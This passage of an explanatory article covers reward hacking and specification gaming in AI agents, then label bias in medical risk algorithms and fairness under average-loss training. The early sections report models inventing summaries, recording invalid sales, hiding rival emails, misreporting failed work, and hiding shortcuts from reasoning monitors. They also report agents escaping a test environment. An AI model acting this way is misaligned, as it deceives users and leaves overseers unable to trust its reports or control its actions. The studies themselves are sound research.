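| Customer service | Help customers, then give each one a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Summarize three articles, one of which is an empty file | Inventing a summary for the empty file |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding a recommendation for a rival email assistant more often than one for a different kind of assistant |
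| Sales | Record the day's valid sales, which fall short of a quota | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy | Pass a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Submitting code that passes all of them |
| Coding, hard | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after learning that a certain wrong answer scores highest | Choosing the wrong answer |
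| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between a good action and a bad one with a high reward | Choosing the bad action |

In the sales setting, the model needs another $45,000 to reach its quota and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000, so an honest record scores worse than a dishonest one. In the data-entry setting, an honest entry can score as well as a made-up one, because the scoring program checks only that there are three entries, one for each file, and that each is between 200 and 500 characters long. A 200-character note explaining that a file was empty would pass. In a transcript that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program and made up a summary in the required format.

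Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, had the lowest. Across models, rates were highest in easy coding, multiple choice with a revealed score, and sales. These models date from 2025, so the ranking matters less now than the study's findings about causes.

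To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first this further training. The second model gamed more often in every pair. The relative increases ranged from 32 to 170 percent (a 170 percent increase would turn a rate of 10 percent into 27 percent). The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, and its first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The next smallest was 56 percent, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

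The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger increase in coding fits the account of training above, since the developers had used many coding problems. The increase in the other settings shows some carry-over from coding to unrelated behaviour, such as hiding emails about the model's competitors.

Part of the increase in gaming reflects greater ability rather than a greater inclination to cheat, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to do so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the training of the leading models, so they could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it teaches.

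All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, so some of their gaming seems to be more automatic than planned.

### What a change of instructions can do

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two remedies that need no retraining. The first lets the model decline an impossible task, for example by skipping the empty file or ending the session without submitting code. This greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their rates. It worked best in data entry, where rates fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent.

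The second remedy is to name the exploit and tell the model not to use it. This lowered the average rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but changed much less in the coding settings. These results are probably better than a real user could expect, because the researchers knew exactly which exploit to forbid.

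### Hard problems that the models had not seen

Programming tasks for training usually come from real projects. A developer copies an old version of the software that has a known bug and asks the model to fix it. If the developer is careless, the copy also contains later versions with the official fix, and the model can find the answer without working it out.

*Coding or Cheating* (Gui, November 2026) tested whether models look for such answers when there are none to find. Gui ran nine models three times on each of 20 tasks from three large projects (the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM). The tasks came from a private collection and were not in any public benchmark. Gui removed later versions from the project history, blocked the network and gave the agents read-only access to files.

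Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. They typically began with an honest attempt and searched when it stalled. Gui grades the searches by how far they go beyond an engineer's normal work. The lowest grade covers searches of the project's history for later versions, the next covers searches of the version-control system's internal storage for deleted material, and the highest covers searches of the rest of the computer. The only two of the 20 tasks that prompted no such search were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a small piece of information about an image format.

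The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline. It did something on the list in only one task, where it inspected the installed software packages. Gui considers this ordinary engineering because the task was to fix a fault in how the project is built.

Gui concludes that the searching is a "learned shortcut", acquired in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible because the searches found nothing and so could not have raised the score here, which suggests that the habit came from elsewhere. Shortcuts should also spread most on hard problems. But Gui did not observe the models' training, and a stuck engineer might look for an existing fix too.

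The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines solution contamination as an agent solving a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic situation that the test imitates. For example, someone facing a new fault can't look up a repair that hasn't been made yet. In one of Gui's runs, a model remembered that a repair existed and tried several ways to get it. It worked out a repair by analysis only after all of those attempts had failed.

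### The spread between current models

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models, which measures how often an agent cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent. The two worst models were Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often than Flash, at 18.6 percent and 8.0 percent.

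Some of the most capable models therefore have the lowest rates. Better optimizers find more exploits when all else is equal, but developers can evidently change other factors that affect the rate. The tracker does not show what changed. Developers may have repaired flawed training environments, or the models may have become better at recognizing a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models in their settings very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation, but a model can recognize a test without saying so.

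Gray Swan also defines cheating fairly broadly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Like the robot with the vase, the agent destroyed something its instruction did not mention, rather than fooling a scoring program.

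Such behaviour can have consequences outside a test. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Stating the intention and then ignoring it

A model might game a task because it has misunderstood what the user wants, in which case better instructions would be enough to fix the problem. But if it can state what the user wants and games the task anyway, that information has too little influence on its choice.

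AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests that had stated rules. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and actions. The monitor could miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

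The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its written reasoning about prohibited actions, then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules in its reasoning but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

*Why do models task game*, an investigation on the Alignment Forum, follows one such case step by step. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a chart in a web application appear in less than 150 milliseconds. A local program measured the speed and checked that the chart still looked the same. The automatic test that would normally enforce both requirements was switched off, and the model could read this in the project's notes. The model was to mark the work as ready if it succeeded and undo its changes if it failed.

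Early in the run, the model wrote that its improvements should not change the output, and it twice reversed changes that did. It eventually had two versions. One took 224 milliseconds and produced exactly the right chart, while the other took 143 milliseconds but only 7.7 percent of its output matched. The model submitted the faster version as a success, reasoning that the instructions did not explicitly require the output to match, and did not mention the mismatch in its description of the work.

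This happened in only 2 of 77 runs, so the case shows that the behaviour exists, not that it is common. But the researchers also showed that the model's gaming depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points. This suggests a tendency to pursue the score rather than a fixed bad habit.

Misunderstood instructions do not explain all of the other observed behavior, either. Some models disregarded explicit instructions to undo their work, or kept improving it after being told that nobody needed it any more. But models often produced misleading reports without writing down any plan to deceive. A model would write that it was going to summarize its work, and then summarize it wrongly. It is unclear how much of this is deception and how much is a learned way of writing reports.

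### A penalty that taught silence

When a model's written reasoning reveals a shortcut, as it sometimes does, developers may want to penalize the model for what it wrote. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its safety work on that model, describes a training run in which the company did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning.

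*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

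The change is larger than it looks from the percentages. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as their telltale features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. Openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, so the 61 percent fall is mostly a change in vocabulary.

The penalty was meant to apply whenever a model took the shortcut, but in practice it depended on whether the model mentioned doing so. If a model took the same shortcut in two attempts, the attempt in which it discussed the shortcut openly was likely to score worse, so training favoured staying silent. Developers would want the opposite, because if a model does take a shortcut, they would much rather know about it.

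Google compared the affected run with a similar one in which the written thoughts were no longer visible to the scoring. In the comparison run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the affected run. That run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

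### Is it gaming or an unclear instruction?

Some apparent gaming may be a reasonable reading of a badly worded task. In the sales setting of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, the instructions call the quota the model's "top priority" and tell it only to "avoid" discounts of more than 10 percent. A human employee might conclude that one large discount on the last day of the quarter was allowed. Recording a colleague's sale as one's own is harder to excuse. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguities may remain, but point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming, so it was possible to work out the intended behaviour.

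Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested the objection. In the original task, taken from an earlier experiment, OpenAI's Astra model was told that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Only a win would score. A strong chess engine was available on the computer, and Astra used it in 20 of 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, without disclosing this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without mentioning engines. In five runs with this definition, Astra never used the engine and lost every game.

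Five runs are enough to show that the wording mattered. If it had made no difference, the chance of all five engine-free runs falling in the group with the definition would be about 1 in 53,000. But the model may still use the engine in some games, since a model that used it 45 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of not using it in any of five games.

Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings three times each, then ran the five most promising ones ten more times. Three of the five led to no engine use, one led to it once, and one led to it three times. The wording that led to it once only replaced "ability" with "own reasoning". The extra runs guard against picking a wording that was lucky the first time, but they cover only one model and one game.

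The test does not show why the wording mattered. Astra may have thought that its ability included its tools, as Hoang suggests, which is a reasonable reading for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. Or it may have understood what the evaluator wanted but treated only explicit limits as binding. Both explanations predict the same results. Asking the model beforehand what the test was for might have helped distinguish them. The test does show that Astra was not simply pursuing the stated score, since it accepted five certain zeros when the instructions were clear.

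In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long argues that even if an unclear instruction explains the result, the user still does not get what they wanted. An experimenter can try every wording and see which one works, but a user has to know in advance that the system will do what they intend.

Clear rules also do not always prevent cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without any rule against cheating, models passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, because 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, so much of it depended on the instructions. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating,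 and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure.

Researchers disagree about ambiguous cases partly because they count different things as cheating. AISI's definition requires a model to break a rule or leave the permitted scope, which makes a charge of cheating easier to defend. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require only that nobody intended the behaviour, which takes more judgement but covers harm that no rule anticipated. Astra's 20 games with the engine would probably count as cheating only under the second definition. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the definitions match.

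## Stand-in measures that undercount a group's needs

A system can also fail people without exploiting anything. Many AI systems only make predictions, such as who will repay a loan or who will become seriously ill. Engineers train such a model on past cases, and the recorded outcome it learns to predict is called its label. Often nobody has recorded the outcome people want to know, so the engineers choose a label that usually correlates with it. If that label understates the outcome for one group, a model that predicts the label accurately will understate it too.

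### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to its sickest patients and measures sickness by medical spending. Spending is $1,000 per illness among patients with good access to care, but $750 among patients with poor access, who see a doctor less often for the same condition. The hospital gives the extra care to everyone whose predicted spending is at least $4,000.

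Patients with good access reach the cut-off at four illnesses, but patients with poor access reach it only at six, because their spending at five illnesses is just $3,750. The hospital therefore turns away some patients who are sicker than others it admits, even if the model predicts everyone's spending to the dollar.

Predicting spending more accurately would not help, though a less accurate model might. Suppose the two groups are the same size at every level of illness, and the model's only input is how many illnesses a patient has. Its best prediction is then $875 per illness for everyone. That is wrong for every patient, but it admits both groups at the same point, about 4.6 illnesses. Removing only the patients' group from the inputs would not achieve this if they still included last year's spending, which reveals much the same information.

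### Cost as a measure of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a commercial product that hospitals and insurers were using across the United States. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. The tools help choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Companies keep these products private, so outside researchers can rarely examine them closely, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with data on the patients' later health.

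The sample came from one large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

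At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 percent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The difference in blood sugar control alone corresponds to a 30 percent difference in mortality, according to earlier research that the study cites.

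But the algorithm did predict costs, as its designers had trained it to do. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A check of whether the scores predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found almost nothing wrong. The average scores would not have raised suspicion either, since Black patients averaged the 52nd percentile and White patients the 50th.

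The problem appears only when we compare patients who are equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Even insured patients may lack transport or time off work, and Black patients may trust the health system less or receive worse treatment from it. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

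To estimate how many places in the program this affected, the researchers simulated a program without the health gap. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real algorithm would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used the illnesses patients actually had during the year, which a model would have to predict.

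### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent, and how many of those patients were Black.

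| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged. The model became noticeably worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost the same share of avoidable costs. Care-management programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they raise some other costs, such as those for primary care, so the fairer label served their purpose almost as well.

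The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data, which covered almost 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested keeping the same data and training process but replacing the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. With this index, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

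That is a large improvement from changing only the label, though it is unclear how much of it would show up in other measures of health. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, requires that the measure of need used to audit a model not be a function of the training label. A new label based partly on predicted health will naturally do well on a count of illnesses. Blood tests and blood pressure, which the researchers used to check the original algorithm, would be a more independent test of the repaired one.

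### When more data makes the problem worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a predictive model all the available data can make the model worse when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this, assuming the model will ignore useless data.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the information a model already has, and Z a feature that the developers might add. Suppose that, among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with a higher label but not with a higher true outcome:

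E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] > 0 and E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] ≤ 0

If the model's prediction is linear in Z, adding Z will then improve its predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the true outcome, as measured by mean squared error.

Models meant to predict crime may be trained to predict future arrests instead. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person is more likely to be arrested again. But heavy policing also means that it takes fewer offences to end up with the same record, so if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is probably less likely to offend. In that case, a model that uses neighbourhood as an input would raise its estimate of the person's risk of offending when it should lower it.

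Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs. One used all 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. For every program size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Because the smaller model still predicted costs, this was only a partial fix, but it needed no new data.

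Removing demographic data does not always correct an undercount. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk algorithm in which one input, family history, was recorded less completely for Black participants. Without race, the algorithm underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of participants in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Whether a feature helps depends on how the errors entered the data, which a test of accuracy on the label cannot show.

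### What has happened since 2019

The study did not name the algorithm, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, but the objection was to using predicted cost to decide who needs care.

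Optum's better argument was that health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). At the hospital in the study, doctors did have further information when they made the final choice. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of risk scores, at the same rates, would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9 percent. The doctors at this hospital therefore corrected very little of the bias.

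Not every risk model has the same fault. The actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own models, which score Medicare patients from their diagnoses, and found no indication of racial bias. Milliman has an interest in that result, but it is also the result one would hope for from models that rely less on how much care people have received.

Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers cover older Americans at public expense, also pays insurers using formulas fitted to past spending. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study of more than 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries that tried to make these payments fairer. One method constrained the formula to meet spending targets for particular racial and ethnic groups, and another adjusted the payments afterwards. Both methods keep spending as the label and correct for its known gaps.

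Many hospitals have not checked their predictive models for accuracy or bias. In a 2023 survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61 percent of the hospitals that used such models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that used models to choose outpatients for follow-up, as in the cost study, were less likely to have run these evaluations than those that used them for inpatients. In the next year's survey, 57 percent were checking all or most of their models for bias. How much these checks protect patients depends on what they test, since the cost algorithm would have passed any test that only compared its predictions with actual costs.

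### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

In the cost study, the better label was in the hospital's records. A study of knee pain shows that training a model on a better label can also reveal useful information in data that people have already examined.

Black patients and lower-income patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Researchers had proposed that the extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from knee damage that the standard grading misses. The cause affects treatment, because surgery can repair a damaged knee but does nothing about stress. The standard measure, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4, and doctors developed it in the 1950s using a population that was not very diverse.

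Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how researchers from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley, again including Obermeyer, tested these explanations. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. The data covered 4,172 patients, and the researchers tested the network on 1,295 of them whose X-rays were not used in training.

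On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Comparing only knees with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9 percent of it. Comparing knees with the same prediction from the network reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43 percent. The network also accounted for more of the gap by income (32 percent, against 16 percent for the grade) and by education (30 percent, against 8 percent).

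The radiologists and the network had looked at the same images. A network trained only to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have had no reason to use features that the grades ignore, however many X-rays it saw. (The researchers did make their network predict the grade and 18 other features of the X-rays as an aid to learning, much as KataGo learns to predict who will own each point on the board. But its main target was pain, and the researchers used only its pain predictions to measure severity.)

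The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognize a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients. The researchers then separated the effect of the target from that of the training data. A network trained without any Black patients still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, and networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much on average. So changing the target helped even when the data was unrepresentative, and more diverse data helped further.

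The results are hard to reconcile with the view that the extra pain comes only from outside the knee. But Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, went too far in concluding that the pain "is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. The network also accounted for only 16 percent of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grade, and the researchers do not know which features of the X-rays it used.

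If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade to judge who might be eligible for knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would double from 11 to 22 percent. This estimate comes from a simulation, and a clinical trial would have to test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for these failures, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends it to computer scientists. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as need, intelligence or teacher effectiveness, so researchers have to infer it from something they can observe. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it is named for, and establishing this takes several kinds of evidence.

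A simpler failure is unreliability, where a measure gives different results even though nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher, Tim Clifford, whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Repeating the measurement exposes this kind of fault, but it would not have exposed the one in the cost label, which could be stable and still be too low for the same people every year.

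Costs have what Jacobs and Wallach call face validity. They look like a plausible measure of need because sicker people generally cost more to treat. Their content validity is weaker, because a measure should reflect the construct and nothing else, and costs also reflect access to care. Their predictive validity is also poor. A measure should predict related facts that did not go into it, but Black and White patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

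Black patients made up only about 12 percent of the sample but 18 percent of the patients the algorithm selected. They were selected at a higher rate than other patients, but not high enough given how ill they were. Jacobs and Wallach treat the 18 percent figure as a further warning sign, but on its own it is weaker evidence than it seems. An auditor who looked only at each group's share of places could easily have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

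Another common check compares a new measure with established ones. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives false reassurance if the established measures have the same flaw. Health care had this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used risk algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

Validity also depends on what people use a measure for. A radiologist could reasonably reply that the Kellgren-Lawrence grade measures visible joint damage, not pain, and does so well enough. UnitedHealth defended its cost model in a similar way. Predicted cost is a good measure for planning a budget, but it becomes a problem when an organization uses it to ration care.

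Evaluations of AI systems also depend on constructs such as "reasoning" or "helpfulness". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to question the practice of having language models grade other models' answers. But according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity still receives little attention in AI evaluation.

### The case for using a proxy anyway

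In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls cost "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's health care needs, and adds that it is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning. Reducing costs was also one of the program's goals, so the designers' choice of cost was not foolish.

A flawed proxy can also be much better than no measure. If the hospital had chosen 3 percent of patients at random, they would have had about 3 percent of all active chronic conditions. The patients selected by the model trained on total costs had 10.5 percent. Of these patients, 14.1 percent were Black, slightly more than under random selection. But the fair comparison is with the model trained on chronic conditions, the best label available. The patients it selected had 14.8 percent of all active chronic conditions.

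The most serious defence of stand-in measures is that true need is often unrecorded. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts who will become homeless. Its label is the use of homelessness services, which misses people who sleep in their cars or on a friend's couch. The researchers kept the label because most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, and the label covers a full 12 months, so it always includes a winter. They add that the same label would probably miss many more people in a warmer place. This is a much stronger defence than convenience, because the researchers state whom the label misses and why there should be few of them.

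The defence fails for both health studies. The hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results, and the knee patients had already filled in questionnaires about their pain, so switching to the better targets required no new measurements.

But those targets are proxies too. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that diagnoses also reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources. If Black patients' illnesses are less likely to be on record, the true health gap at equal scores was even larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. Need is also only a proxy for benefit, because the program is meant to help the patients who will gain most from it, and the sickest are not always the easiest to help.

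Defenders of proxies also argue that human judgement, the alternative, may be worse. "It's worth remembering that humans are biased, too," as Obermeyer told Scientific American. His study partly supports this, since the doctors corrected far less of the bias than a change of label would have. However, they had already seen the algorithm's scores, so the study does not show how they would have chosen without them. In the knee study, the standard grade was itself a human judgement, and the model improved on it by learning from what patients said about their own pain. Both results favour using an algorithm, but with a different label.

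When the true outcome is missing, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it for a small sample of people. A sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which proxy, or which set of features, comes closest to the true outcome. Comparing labels may also take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the three labels from the cost study. The method identified the less biased label using 1,024 patient records, 3 percent of those available.

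## Averages that hide small groups

Even an objective that measures everyone correctly can neglect some people because of how it combines the measurements. Engineers usually train a model to minimize its average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one person or example. A group that makes up 10 percent of the data has a 10 percent weight in the average, so a model can do very badly on that group and still have a low average loss.

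Suppose a speech recognizer has one setting that has to be the same for everyone. The best value is 0 for 90 percent of users and 1 for the other 10 percent, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their own best value. At a setting of θ, the average loss is

0.9θ² + 0.1(1 − θ)²

The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.1, where the majority's loss is 0.01 and the minority's is 0.81. The average there is 0.09, which does not show that one user in ten has a loss 81 times as large as everyone else's.

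Suppose 90 percent of users want a setting θ, which can range from 0 to 1, to be 0, and the other 10 percent want it to be 1. Minimizing the average absolute distance between θ and what users want is harsher on the minority than minimizing the average squared distance. The average absolute distance is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), or 0.1 + 0.8θ, which is lowest at θ = 0. The formula counts the minority's preference, but the chosen setting would be the same if the minority made up 49 percent of users or none at all.

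The designers could instead minimize the loss of whichever group does worst. The best setting is then 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25.

| What the designers minimize | Setting | Majority's squared loss | Minority's squared loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average absolute distance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Worst group's loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

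Moving the setting from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers each minority user's loss by 0.56 and raises each majority user's loss by 0.24. Majority users outnumber minority users nine to one, so the average loss gets much worse.

### When badly served users leave

The neglect can also grow over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that keep retraining a model on data from their current users. If a group has λ users and an average loss of R, its expected size in the next round is

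λ · ν(R) + b

where b is the number of newcomers and ν(R) is the share of existing users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

Suppose the speech recognizer has 1,000 users, a share e^(−R) of each group stays, and nobody new joins. Of the 900 majority users, 891 stay, but of the 100 minority users, only about 44 stay. The minority's share falls from 10 to 4.8 percent, so retraining moves the setting from 0.1 to 0.048, and the minority's loss rises from 0.81 to 0.91. But the average loss halves, from 0.09 to 0.045, because fewer people with high losses remain. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out this perverse effect, in which the overall figures improve as a badly served group shrinks.

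Starting with equal groups does not prevent this. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and a classifier that was accurate for both. Random fluctuations eventually left one group slightly smaller, retraining favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared. The balance is even more fragile when error is measured by absolute distance, because a majority of one user moves the best setting all the way to the larger group's side.

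The loop requires that people can leave and that the service learns only from those who stay. It fits a keyboard app better than a hospital's risk score, which patients cannot opt out of as easily.

### Minimizing the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its worst average loss across a set of possible populations, instead of its average loss on a single population. If the designers know which group each training example belongs to, they can minimize the largest group loss directly, as in the last row of the table. They often do not know, because online services rarely ask users about their accent or ethnicity.

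Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimize the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the training data, within a limit. If the weights in the speech example can at most double the minority's share to 20 percent, the best setting is 0.2, and the loss is 0.04 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. If the weights can shift entirely to the minority, the best setting is 0.5. The designers base the limit on the size of the smallest group they want to protect, so they need to estimate its size but don't need to know who belongs to it. In practice, the method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and penalizes the rest by the square of the excess.

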